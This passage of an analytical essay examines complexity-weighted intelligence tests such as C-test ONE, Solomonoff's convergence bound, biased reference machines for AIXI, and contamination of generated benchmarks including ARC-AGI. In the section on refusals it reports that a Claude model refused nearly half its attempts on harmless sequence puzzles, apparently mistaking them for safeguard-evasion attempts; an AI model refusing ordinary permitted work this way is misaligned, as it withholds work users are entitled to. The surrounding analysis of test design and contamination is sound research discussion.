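The time term adds almost nothing. Qwen3-14B could use at most 12,000 tokens on a description, which limits the term to 13.6 bits, while the descriptions take up to 367 bits. The term mainly helps to order the easy items that need no description. Hernández-Orallo keeps it for theoretical reasons and expects it to matter more in tasks that take billions of tokens.

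Counting characters, which requires no language model, reproduces most of the full result. The comparison is slightly unfair because it uses only items that had already passed the language models' checks. Among the harder half of the items, Kt also predicted the success of the six strongest examinees better than length did (−0.48 against −0.31). But with only 51 items, the statistical tests cannot distinguish Kt from the cost of the whole sequence, or even from the cost of the visible terms.

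Each difficulty is also an upper limit, because the search may miss a description that takes fewer bits. For example, another item begins yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5, where each term contains the last three letters of a month in reverse order. Qwen3-14B succeeded with the hint "Month names reversed", which takes 39.5 bits. The pipeline did not test "Months spelled backwards", which takes 37.2 bits and would quite possibly have worked.

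The opposite error, rating a hard item as easy, would be more serious. A rule such as "the first byte of a standard hash of n" is short to state, so the formula would rate it as easy, but its output looks random and an examinee has little chance of finding it. The test avoids most of these cases because a language model without a code interpreter cannot calculate a hash and so cannot certify the item.

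### The region from 190 to 380 bits

GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted success falls below one third at 190 bits, and the hardest certified item is at 380. Hernández-Orallo calls the range between them a supra-intelligence window, where the test could still measure models stronger than today's. The window depends heavily on the choice of reference machine. With Phi-4-reasoning, it runs only from 178 to 187 bits. With Qwen3-8B, there is no window, because the fitted curve would fall to one third only at 283 bits, and the hardest item is at 190.

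Even under Qwen3-14B, only ten items exceed 190 bits, and only one exceeds 303. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of the ten on most of its attempts. The 95 per cent interval for its true success rate is 3 to 56 per cent, which is too wide to establish that the rate is below one third.

Two of the ten sequences probably do not belong in this group. Their descriptions spell out lists that Qwen3-14B failed to recall, such as the colours of the rainbow, and the six strongest examinees solved one on 78 per cent of attempts and the other on 61 per cent. The other eight were hard for all examinees, though for different reasons.

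Item 0003, at 201 bits, starts with the numbers 1 and 3. At each step, the rule prints the chemical symbol for the smaller number and replaces that number with its double, subtracting 118 if the result exceeds 118. The atomic numbers begin 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16. GPT-5.6 Sol found the doubling and the limit of 118 but missed the second number, so it kept doubling the last term. Claude Sonnet 5 was right on all three attempts. However, the rule eventually prints every block of eight elements twice, so examinees, who saw 60 terms, could also have answered by copying the previous block.

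Item 0084, at 303 bits, pairs each of the seven coloured balls in snooker with a number. The fourth term's ball is brown, which is worth 4 points. The rule multiplies 4 by 4, squares the result to get 256, adds the digits to get 13, adds 4 to get 17 and reverses the digits to get 71, so the term is brown 71. If the last number is even, the rule also halves it. No examinee solved it in 36 attempts, although most continued the colours correctly.

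The visible terms save only 12 of the 303 bits needed to describe this rule. But 303 bits may greatly overstate the work needed to find it. An examinee who could run code and chose from 20 operations at each of six steps would have 20^6, or 64 million, possible chains to search, which is about 26 bits. They could quickly eliminate the wrong chains by checking them against the 60 visible terms. This would work only if the 20 operations included the right ones, but digit sums and reversals are common in number puzzles.

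### Rival answers that the check missed

After the experiments, Hernández-Orallo found that three of the 51 items had a simpler reading than the intended one. In one, the visible terms are the numbered words of "mary had a little lamb". In the answer key, the same five words start again, but examinees continued the nursery rhyme. Removing the three items strengthens the correlation between difficulty and success to −0.84.

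Another of the three shows a gap in the check. It pairs Greek letters with the last digits of the Fibonacci numbers. The five visible numbers are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the next is 8 whether or not the rule keeps only the last digit. The two rules first differ at the seventh term, which is 13 in the ordinary Fibonacci sequence and 3 in the answer key. The examinee must supply five terms, but the pipeline looks only for rival rules that differ at the first of them, so it could not have caught this ambiguity.

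Item 0146, the hardest in the test, seems to have the same fault. It takes words in turn from four lists of four, reverses the letters and adds the position, so "clergyman" becomes namygrelc1. Examinees saw 13 terms, which included only three words from the list "silent, jingle, deck, joy". They had to guess that the missing word was "joy" and that "cratchit" came after "scrooge, marley, fred". One attempt in 36 was marked correct.

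Replacing "joy" with another word from a Christmas carol, such as "hark", would hardly change the rule's complexity. The altered rule would fit all 13 visible terms and first differ from the original at the sixteenth, which is one of the five terms examinees had to supply. By the test's definition, the item should probably have failed the rival check. Without this item, the region above 190 bits would end at 303 bits instead of 380.

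A separate experiment suggests that six written rivals are enough. Under Qwen3-14B, any four of the six would have led to the same decision on every item. This is because the mechanical rivals account for most of the blocking, so the experiment provides little evidence about rivals that Gemini did not generate.

Hernández-Orallo proposes two improvements, which are to treat the reference machine's own unaided continuation as a rival and to use a program to recompute rules that are formal enough. The first would have flagged the item about tastes, since Qwen3-14B's own continuation used only four of them. Both could still miss a rival that differs only at a later term, unless the check also compared all five terms of the answer.

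### Refusals, marking and newer models

The test counts a refusal or a reply that reaches the token limit as a failure. This rule affects the Claude models most. Claude Fable 5.1 originally refused 100 of its 213 attempts, perhaps because strings such as hcr3 look like efforts to get around its safeguards. Hernández-Orallo therefore used versions of three Claude models that pass a refused request to another model. That model seems to have written about two fifths of the replies credited to Claude Fable 5.1, so the score reflects the performance of both models.

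GPT-5 nano ran out of tokens without answering on 73 attempts. With credit for the terms before the first mistake, it scored 40.9 per cent overall and 62.3 per cent on the attempts it answered. The unanswered items may have been harder, and doubling the token limit for Claude Sonnet 5 did not reduce the share of its replies that were cut off. Still, the missing answers make comparisons between models less reliable. They have little effect on the difficulty scale, as the correlation stays at −0.79 when the three Claude models' missing answers are excluded.

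Gemini 3.6 Flash also marked the answers, including its own, but there is little sign that it gained an unfair advantage. A mechanical comparison showed that it wrongly accepted one of its own answers and zero to three from each of the other examinees, and never rejected a correct answer. Its ability was 12 bits higher than predicted from its Epoch score, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no part in building the test, exceeded its own prediction by 11 bits.

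The strongest OpenAI model tested was already out of date when the results appeared. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. No later run of C-test ONE or reply to it seems to have been published by early December, so it is unknown how many of the ten hardest items newer models can solve.

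## Can simplicity-weighted scoring be defended?

Most of these tests favour short programs at some stage. In the C-test and C-test ONE, the simplest rule determines the correct answer. In the AIQ test, simpler environments carry more weight, and in the KoLMogorov Test, a shorter program earns more credit. A designer can defend this by arguing that simple rules are more likely to be true, that whoever generates the items knows how probable each rule is, or that people agree on which rule is simplest. A designer who appeals to length must also account for its dependence on the programming language.

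### Solomonoff's convergence bound

The argument from truth rests on a theorem that Ray Solomonoff published in 1978. A predictor based on his prior sees a sequence one symbol at a time and gives each possible next symbol a probability. If it gave probability p to the symbol that then appears, its loss is −log₂ p bits. Certainty costs nothing, a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and a probability of 1/1,024 costs 10 bits. The theorem compares this predictor with one that knows the source of the data:

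expected total loss − expected total loss of a predictor that knows the source ≤ −log₂ w,

where w is the weight that the prior gives to the source.

The result follows because the prior is a weighted average over all the sources it includes. It therefore gives any data at least w times the probability that the true source gives, where w is the true source's weight. Taking logarithms turns the factor w into the additive constant −log₂ w.

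Suppose the source is a fixed rule with a weight of 2^(−12). A predictor that uses the rule loses no bits, so Solomonoff's predictor loses at most 12 bits over the infinite sequence. Each time it gives the right symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, it loses at least 1 bit, so this can happen at most 12 times.

The theorem assumes the source is effective, meaning that a program can compute its probabilities or at least approach them steadily from below. Fair coins, powers of two and the digits of π qualify.

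The bound limits the total loss but not when it occurs. A test item shows a few terms and asks for one or a few more, and the predictor could make all its mistakes on the terms it is asked for. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that if the shortest program for a binary sequence is longer than m bits, the predictor isn't guaranteed to make fewer than m errors.

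No real examinee can have Solomonoff's guarantee. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a simple version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, a program can build a sequence by computing the predictor's probabilities at each step and adding a symbol to which it gave 1/2 or less. The predictor never learns this sequence.

### Grue and the source of the guarantee

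The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised an older difficulty in 1955. An emerald is "grue" if it has already been observed and is green, or has not yet been observed and is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions disagree about the next one. "All emeralds are green" seems simpler than "All emeralds are grue", but only in a language with a basic word for green. In a language whose basic words were instead "grue" and "bleen" (observed and blue, or unobserved and green), speakers would have to define green as grue if observed and bleen if not.

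In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) restates the riddle in terms of programs. Ten observed zeros fit both a program that prints zeros forever and one that switches to ones after the tenth zero. The first program is shorter in Python, but the second is shorter on a "gruesome" machine with different basic operations. Likewise, the chord rule matches doubling for five terms and then differs from it.

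Solomonoff's theorem doesn't settle which machine to use, because it holds for all of them. In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2016) examines the argument that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth because Solomonoff's predictors prefer simple continuations and are reliable. He replies with a theorem by Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter that Solomonoff's predictors, taken over all universal machines, are exactly the predictors that average over every effective source with positive, effective weights. Every such average has the same kind of loss bound, however it distributes the weights.

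If a predictor gives one rule weight 2^(−12) and another 2^(−15), it loses at most 12 bits if the first rule is true and at most 15 if the second is. Swapping the weights swaps these limits, but the predictor still learns either rule in the end. The guarantee comes from giving the true source some weight, and preferring one source over another only affects how much the predictor may lose first. Sterkenburg concludes that the argument assumes an effective source and shows reliability for effective sources, so it does not justify Occam's razor.

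I find no good answer to this in the theorem itself.

Defenders of the approach reply that the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate, because predictors based on different machines converge. Neth answers that this convergence holds for the full priors, which no computer can calculate, while computable approximations to them need not converge. A defender can therefore appeal to convergence or to practical use, but not to both. Even guaranteed convergence in the limit would be little help for a test that shows five or even sixty terms.

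### Do natural processes favour simple outputs?

There is also empirical evidence that simple patterns are common. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, studied what happens when a fixed process receives random inputs. They argue that for many processes the probability of an output x obeys

P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b),

where K̃(x) is an estimate of the output's complexity from a compression method, and a and b are constants that depend on the process. They tested the bound on the folding of RNA molecules, a model of the body's daily rhythm, a financial model and a model of plant growth. For RNA sequences of 55 letters, fewer than 0.1 per cent of the possible shapes accounted for half of all sequences, and the common shapes were simple.

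The result holds only if the process is simple, has many outputs and far more inputs, is nonlinear, and does not mainly produce outputs that only look random, such as the digits of π. Dingle and colleagues give a counterexample. They multiplied strings of 32 bits by a table of randomly chosen +1s and −1s and kept only the sign of each result. A few outputs were still far more common than the rest, but they were no simpler. When the researchers built the table from a simple repeating pattern, the preference for simple outputs returned.

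Even under these conditions, the formula gives only an upper bound, so a simple output can still be rare. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) examines such outputs. For one class of simple machines, complexity-based predictions were right only 63 per cent of the time under uniform sampling. According to the paper, this somewhat weakens the case for simpler hypotheses. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* lists other systems that show simplicity bias, including proteins and deep neural networks, but *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* reports that nobody has yet determined which systems will show it.

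The strength of the preference varies too. In the four models, a ranged from 0.13 to 0.60. If one output is 3 bits more complex than another, the bound falls by a factor of between 1.3 and 3.5, whereas Solomonoff's prior would give a factor of 8 for 3 bits of program length. The comparison is rough, because a compression method measures complexity on its own scale. Still, the evidence supports expecting simplicity in some natural data far better than it supports a precise rule for how probability falls with each added bit, and a generator's data are not natural.

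### How four bits reverse the odds

An output's complexity depends on the language used to describe it. The usual response to this worry is the invariance theorem, under which switching machines changes the complexity by at most a constant c, roughly the length of a translator between the two machines.

Suppose that, in some language, doubling takes 12 bits and the chord rule takes 15. A prior of 2^(−ℓ) then favours doubling by 2³, or 8 to 1. A second language has a shortcut that saves 4 bits on the chord rule.

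| Language | Doubling | Chord rule | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 bits | 15 bits | 8 to 1 for doubling |
| With a shortcut for chords | 12 bits | 11 bits | 2 to 1 for the chord rule |

The 4-bit change is well within the theorem's bound, since translators between real programming languages are much longer than that. But it still changes the odds between the two rules by a factor of 16, however long the output is. Longer data help by ruling out rival rules. For example, a sixth term of 32 rules out the chord rule in every language.

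The order of choices also matters. Once two machines are fixed, the difference between a sequence's complexity on one and on the other stays below a constant, however long the sequence is. But a test designer with a short item and a free choice of language can choose the machines after the sequence is fixed, and then the difference, in Sterkenburg's words, "can be literally anything".

A margin between the best rule and its rivals gives some protection against a change of language. Such a change can lengthen one rule by up to c bits and shorten another by the same amount, so a margin is certain to survive only if it exceeds 2c. C-test ONE's tolerance of 20.6 bits is therefore certain to be enough only for values of c up to about 10 bits, but the difficulty of a single item differed by 91 bits between two of its reference models. The tolerance does exclude grue-type rules ("the same rule,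 except at the next term"), but only because exceptions take many bits to state in English.

### Reference machines built to mislead

For interactive tests such as AIQ, a bad machine can do more damage. In 2009, Hibbard, in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed how to build a universal machine that favours any chosen environment:

- The one-bit program 1 runs the favoured environment.
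- A program that starts with between 1 and n zeros, followed by a 1, never stops.
- After n + 1 zeros, the machine runs the rest of the program normally.

The favoured environment has a complexity of 1 bit, so its weight is 1/2. The weights of all the other environments add up to less than 2^(−n), which is under a thousandth for n = 10. An agent's score is therefore half its reward in the favoured environment, plus a very small amount from the others. If the favoured environment were a game of chess, Deep Blue would count as one of the most intelligent agents in existence.

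Leike and Hutter show that the choice of machine can also cause bad behaviour in AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure. For any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, their "dogmatic" prior gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. With a tolerance of ε = 0.01, this environment gets about 99 per cent of the weight, so AIXI expects at most about 1 per cent of the maximum reward from departing. It keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than that from following it, and so never discovers that departing would not actually end its rewards.

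An AIXI agent built on such a machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the weights come from an ordinary machine. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the weights come from a machine chosen to favor it. Sequence prediction is safer because the data keep arriving whatever is predicted, and changing the machine alters the number of errors only by a constant.

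Requiring only that an acceptable machine can imitate an ordinary one using a short translator is too weak, because the dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01 needs only 7 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. Requiring a short translator in both directions would exclude more machines, but as Leike and Hutter say, it moves the problem to the choice of the ordinary machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine by asking which ones other machines can imitate most easily, but the calculation has no stable solution. Solomonoff looked for an objective machine for a long time, and later accepted the choice as subjective prior information.

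These machines are contrived, and nothing suggests that the AIQ test's BF language has a dogma built in. But they show that not every universal machine is suitable. Hibbard recommends an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, arguing that people describe the physical world largely in numbers.

### When the designer knows the generator

A test designer has a defence that is not open to a scientist. The designer chose the process that produced the data, so the probability of each hidden program is a known fact about the test. By Bayes' rule, the probability that program f produced the data is

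P(f | data) = P(f) / Σ P(g),

where P(f) is the probability that the generator draws f, and the sum runs over all the programs g that reproduce the data.

Suppose the generator draws a program of ℓ bits with probability proportional to 2^(−ℓ), and that only doubling (12 bits) and the chord rule (15 bits) fit 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Doubling then has probability 8/9 and the chord rule 1/9. A perfect solver answers 32 and is right 8 times in 9. If an examinee did much better than that over many such items, the examiner should suspect a leak.

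This reasoning makes no claim about nature, so neither grue nor Sterkenburg's argument applies to it. If a generator drew the two rules equally often, the right probabilities would be 1/2 and 1/2, whatever the rules' lengths. Switching to the language with the shortcut for chords would change the generator, making it a different test with different right answers. If the generator also limits program length and running time, a computer can in principle find every program that fits, which avoids both halves of Neth's dilemma.

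The solver has to add up the weights of the programs behind each answer, because the shortest program does not always give the best answer. For example, if one 12-bit program continues the data with 32 and three 13-bit programs continue it with 31, the odds are 3 to 2 in favour of 31, because each 13-bit program has half the weight of the 12-bit one.

The designer must also account for any filtering that depends on the hidden program, because it changes the odds between the rules that fit the visible terms. For example, discarding every item whose hidden program is not the shortest that fits raises the probability of doubling from 8/9 to 1. Filtering on the visible terms alone leaves the odds unchanged, since every rule that fits would have produced the same terms.

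### Scoring against the Bayes-optimal predictor

Marking a single answer right or wrong wastes information, because it treats a solver who is 60 per cent sure of 32 like one who is 99 per cent sure. A designer can ask for probabilities instead and apply a proper scoring rule, which is one that gives the best expected score to an examinee who reports the true probabilities. The logarithmic loss is such a rule. If the examinee gives 32 a probability q, the expected loss in the example is

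−(8/9) log₂ q − (1/9) log₂(1 − q).

The expected loss is lowest at q = 8/9. The Bayes-optimal predictor, which applies Bayes' rule with the generator's true probabilities, outputs this value and has an average loss of 0.503 bits.

| Probability given to 32 | Expected loss in bits | Gap to the Bayes-optimal predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 8/9 | 0.503 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.751 | 0.248 |
| 1/2 | 1.000 | 0.497 |
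| 1/3 | 1.474 | 0.971 |

On a single item, luck can hide the gap. When the hidden rule is doubling, the examinee who said 99 per cent loses 0.014 bits and the Bayes-optimal predictor loses 0.170. When it is the chord rule, the losses are 6.64 and 3.17. Judging only by outcomes, an examiner would need about 85 such items before the average gap exceeded twice its standard error. An examiner who can calculate the true probabilities P(y) has no need to wait for outcomes, because the expected gap follows from the examinee's probabilities q(y) alone:

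gap = Σ P(y) log₂ [P(y) / q(y)].

This calculation requires a search through all the programs that might fit, which is trivial at 15 bits and infeasible at 60. For harder items, the examiner can still record the loss on the term that the hidden program produced. The scoring rule remains proper even if nobody knows the true probabilities, so it ranks examinees fairly over enough items. But without those probabilities, the examiner can't tell how far the best examinee is from perfect.

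### If the examinee is not told the distribution

A flawless reasoner could produce the last row of the table. An examinee who assumed the language with the shortcut for chords would give 32 a probability of 1/3 and lose almost one bit more than necessary on every such item. The gap would then reflect a wrong guess about the generator as well as any weakness in inference. Chan and Cotterell's method had a similar problem on CodeARC, where the language model's prior did not match the benchmark's functions.

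A designer can avoid the problem by publishing the generator's probabilities or by letting the examinee learn them. The argument behind Solomonoff's bound applies to generators as well as to rules. Suppose an examinee considers 1,000 possible generators equally likely, including the real one, and sees the right answer after each item. If it averages over them by Bayes' rule, its extra loss over the whole test is at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Over 100 items, that is about 0.1 bits per item, compared with 0.97 for an examinee that never revises its assumption.

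Fully disclosing the distribution over programs changes what the test measures, because examinees no longer have to judge which kinds of rule are plausible. Scientists have to make that judgment, but an examinee who knows the distribution only has to find the programs that fit and add up their weights. That is still demanding when the programs are long.

### Simplicity as a shared convention

One defence of simplicity-weighted scoring is that it follows a convention. People who set number puzzles rarely have a generator in mind, and they rely on solvers to see the same rule as the simplest. On this view, the solver's task after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 is to work out which continuation a setter would intend, and 32 is correct for much the same reason that a word has its usual meaning. This defence doesn't depend on any claim about nature or universal machines, and the items are fair to anyone who shares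 the convention.

Hernández-Orallo builds this idea into C-test ONE. He writes that using language models as reference machines fixes "the representations to human culture". Familiar concepts then get short descriptions, which excludes gruesome languages without requiring proof that they are unnatural.

The drawback is that this reintroduces a human standard. An examinee whose concepts differ from those of humans could reason correctly and still lose marks, and a model trained on human writing has an advantage that has little to do with inference. C-test ONE's item about basic tastes shows how unreliable the convention can be even among people.

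Relying on convention need not bring back the whole human ceiling. People can agree on a language using easy cases, and a computer can then apply it to programs that nobody could read. But if two 300-bit rules differ by 3 bits, no person has any sense of which is simpler, and the preference for one comes only from the language's design. A designer who relies on convention should at least fix the language before seeing the items or the examinees' answers.

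### Choosing the key

Simplicity is a poor reason for calling one answer correct when a rival is almost as short. It doesn't show that the answer is true, and a modest change of language can reverse the ranking. A wide margin makes the choice much safer. If the generator picks programs with probability proportional to 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is length in bits, and the only rival is 10 bits longer, the rival is the hidden program only once in 1,025 cases. But checking rivals one at a time can miss many longer programs that together favor another answer. Levin's coding theorem implies that an answer produced by many programs also has a short one, but only up to a constant that is too large to ignore in a short item.

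When the generator is known, a better option is to use the hidden program's own output as the answer key and have the examinee give probabilities instead of a single answer. Ambiguous items then do no harm, because the best response to them is to divide the probability among the plausible answers.

### Weighting tasks

Hibbard observes that Occam's razor applies to answers, whereas the programs in an intelligence test are questions. A longer program poses a harder question and arguably deserves more weight. Weighting by simplicity also compresses the strongest agents' scores into a narrow range at the top of the AIQ scale.

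Yet a test of induction needs a generator that makes some continuations more likely than others. If every binary sequence of a given length is equally likely, half of those that fit the visible terms continue with 0 and half with 1, so all predictors do equally well on average. Hibbard (2011), in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proves a similar result for a version of the intelligence measure with finite environments. Favouring short programs is one workable way to make some continuations more likely.

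How often a task appears and how much it counts are separate decisions, but the second can cancel the effect of the first. Suppose the generator draws doubling eight times as often as the 15-bit chord rule, and the designer makes items from the chord rule worth eight times as many points. Answering 31 then earns as much on average as answering 32. The designer can avoid this by basing an item's value only on what the examinee sees, such as the length of the shortest program that fits the visible terms. The value is then the same whichever rule generated the item, so 32 remains the best answer. Drawing short programs more often is therefore defensible, but giving them more points needs a separate argument, and none of these sources contains one.

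### Grading answers

Extra credit for a shorter program is easiest to defend when compression is the stated goal. This is the case in the KoLMogorov Test, so its scoring does not require believing that shorter programs are truer. The choice of programming language still affects the scores, by a factor of about nine in one of the test's comparisons. This is no more unfair than any other contest rule if every examinee knows the language and the bit-counting method in advance, but the resulting ranking holds only for that language.

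The defence is weaker if the extra credit is supposed to reward the explanation most likely to be right. Shorter programs then deserve more credit only to the extent that the generator is more likely to produce them. InAbHyD's quality score, for example, rewards economy but does not account for how often the generator withholds each kind of fact. An examiner who knows those frequencies would do better to grade an explanation by the probability that it is the hidden one. Without them, the examiner can run submitted programs on new inputs to test directly whether shorter ones predict better.

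## How generated tasks resist contamination, and where they fail

Publishing a generator's probabilities makes the scoring fair, but it also gives AI developers an unlimited supply of practice questions. How much this damages the test depends on what the examinee has learned from those questions.

### Three kinds of advance knowledge

Suppose a test item gives the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, the correct next term is 31, and three models get it right. The first was trained on this item, which is instance contamination. The second wasn't, but it was trained on a million other items from the same or a similar generator, which is generator contamination. The third was trained on the OEIS entry for the number of regions that chords form in a circle, so it has prior knowledge of the rule and would have it even if the test didn't exist.

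Test designers often claim resistance to contamination without separating these cases. Naik and colleagues call PBEBench inherently resistant because it can produce new items at will. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues say that increasing complexity protects SuperARC, although its published scores come from a fixed list. *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2026) describes its collection of task generators as "immune to benchmark contamination" because every item is new. At best, these arguments apply only to instance contamination.

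| Defence | Instance contamination | Generator contamination | Prior knowledge of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh sampling | Works if the generator has far more tasks than the training data cover | No effect | Helps only if the generator avoids known rules |
| Secret test set | Works until the items leak | No effect if public items resemble the secret ones | No effect |
| Renamed symbols | Defeats memory of the exact item | Little effect | Removes hints but leaves the rule recognisable |
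| New generator | Works | Works until developers train on it or on something similar | Helps only if its rules are unfamiliar |

Renaming the symbols in an item changes how it looks but not its rule. A designer can permute the ten colours of an ARC grid in 10!, or about 3.6 million, ways. This stops a model from relying on memorised grids, but not from applying a rule it has learned.

Prior knowledge is the hardest of the three to remove, and some designers don't try. Hernández-Orallo treats recall as part of what C-test ONE measures and counts the bits needed to identify what is recalled. Identifying one sequence in the OEIS takes almost 20 bits, since 20 bits can distinguish about a million entries. A known rule therefore counts as easy to describe, but the examinee still has to pick it out. Whether a remembered sequence counts as contamination depends on whether the test is meant to measure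 knowledge.

An examinee can also obtain answers during the test. AlphaEvolve's programs got them from an oracle that revealed too much, which none of these four defences would have prevented.

### How much of a generator can training cover?

Fresh sampling protects a test only if new items rarely repeat old ones. Suppose a generator has 20 operations and builds each program by applying five of them in a row, with repeats allowed. It has 20^5, or 3.2 million, programs. If there are N programs and a developer draws M training examples at random, the expected share of programs that appear at least once is

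1 − (1 − 1/N)^M ≈ 1 − e^(−M/N).

With 10 million examples, M/N is 3.125, so each program appears about three times on average, and about 96 per cent of programs are expected to appear at least once. Each additional operation multiplies the number of programs by 20.

| Operations in a row | Number of programs | Share covered by 10 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 million | 96% |
| 6 | 64 million | 14% |
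| 7 | 1.28 billion | 0.8% |
| 8 | 25.6 billion | 0.04% |

A developer would need about 80 billion examples to cover 96 per cent of the programs with eight operations. Ten million is a realistic number, since Lacombe and colleagues generated that many in about three days on 48 processor threads and released them for training.

The last column overstates resistance to contamination because many different programs compute the same function. Reversing a list twice does nothing, and sorting a list gives the same result whether or not it was reversed first. Similarly, if five rules in PBEBench don't affect one another, all 120 orders give the same function. In PBEBench-Lite, 63 of the 1,008 items have no relations between rules that make their order matter.

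In an extreme case, the 20 operations are multiplication by each of the first 20 prime numbers. Order then never matters, so the 25.6 billion programs with eight operations compute only C(27, 8) = 2,220,075 different functions. Ten million training examples would contain only 0.04 per cent of the programs, but a newly drawn program would compute the same function as one of them about 97 per cent of the time.

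Programs that compute different functions can produce the same item. If the examinee sees five terms and gives the sixth, doubling and the trick polynomial Q with a sixth term of 32 produce identical items. To estimate how often test items repeat training items, a designer should therefore compare the visible data and answer keys instead of the source code.

Low coverage doesn't protect against generator contamination. A model trained on the multiplication tasks could learn to divide the output by the input, and would then solve every item in the family, including those it had never seen. With more varied tasks, it could learn what each of the 20 operations does and which combinations to try first. The test would still contain new items, but the model would have much less to discover than an examinee without that training.

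### How ARC-AGI was built and scored

ARC-AGI is the best-documented case of these defences being tested. People wrote its tasks, so it relies on secrecy and variety instead of sampling new tasks.

François Chollet published the first version of ARC in 2019. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that each task follows a different rule and shows at least two pairs of grids, usually about three. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97 and 98 per cent, and between them solved every task.

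The examinee may submit two answers for each test grid. If each answer had an independent 50 per cent chance of being correct, at least one would be correct 75 per cent of the time. The second answer also helps when a task is underdetermined, because a solver that can't decide between two rules can submit the output of each.

The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best private score rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent in 2024. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the 2024 competition showed the need for a harder version. Shortly after the competition ended, a preview of OpenAI's o3 also did very well on hidden tasks from the first version.

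The second version appeared in March 2025 with the same format, but its tasks require longer chains of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds on a typical task, compared with 30 on the first version. At least two people solved each task the designers kept. The hidden tasks form two sets of 120. One set is fully private. The designers use the other, the semi-private set, to test commercial models through the model companies' servers, so it carries some risk of a leak.

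The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent. Commercial models scored higher, but on the less protected tasks. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6 per cent, and a program by Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31 to 54 per cent by making it revise its answers repeatedly. A year later, four competition teams passed 85 per cent on the private tasks, and the best scored 91.25 per cent (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

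The third version, from March 2026, replaced the pairs of grids with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told how to win. The designers made 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, and deliberately gave the hidden games different mechanics. They also checked new games for originality, judging two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions joined together.

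A player gets no second answer, because every action counts. If the agent finishes a level in a actions and the human baseline is h, its score for the level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

The baseline is a good but not exceptional human result, such as the third-best of five. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent. In a game with five levels, the fifth counts five times as much as the first, and an agent that completes only the first three can score at most 6/15, or 40 per cent.

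When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard test software and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). The winning competition entry, which had to run offline on limited hardware, scored 72.56.

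### A model that recognised the format

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, found signs of familiarity with the earlier versions when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the grids as tables of integers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC's colour code.

Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model's training data contained a good deal of ARC material. They can't tell whether Google included it on purpose or how much it raised the score. The conclusion about exposure is sound, because the model couldn't have inferred magenta from a table of integers. But the public tasks use the same colour code, so the remark doesn't show that the model had seen any hidden task, and knowing the colours isn't enough to solve one.

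*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could prepare a model for the hidden tasks without access to them. A model writes new tasks in the style of the public ones and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of tasks. If the hidden tasks resemble the public ones closely enough, the model has little left to work out during the test. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions of the benchmark, "either incidentally or intentionally", though the colour code is the only direct evidence it presents.

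CompressARC, a network of only 76,000 parameters, gives some idea of what is possible without any prior exposure. It starts from random values for each puzzle and trains only on that puzzle, looking for a short description of it. It solved 20 per cent of the public evaluation tasks in the first version of ARC and 4 per cent of those in the second. It had no earlier training, so contamination of its weights can't explain those results, although its designers knew ARC.

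### Learning the family or gaining the ability

*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two forms of overfitting, meaning gains on a test that don't carry over to other problems. Task-specific overfitting comes from preparing for the same games that appear in the test. Domain-specific overfitting comes from preparing for games of that kind, either by training on imitations or by writing ARC strategies into the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. These correspond roughly to instance and generator contamination, except that people can also write the knowledge into software.

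The foundation tested the difference by hiring researchers to build general-purpose harnesses around three public games, and then trying them on the whole public set. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of the game TR87, but stayed at 0 on another game, BP35. *ARC-AGI-3* presents this as clear evidence that success on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. But neither game was among the three that the researchers had targeted, so the result suggests only that the harness worked on some new games and not on others.

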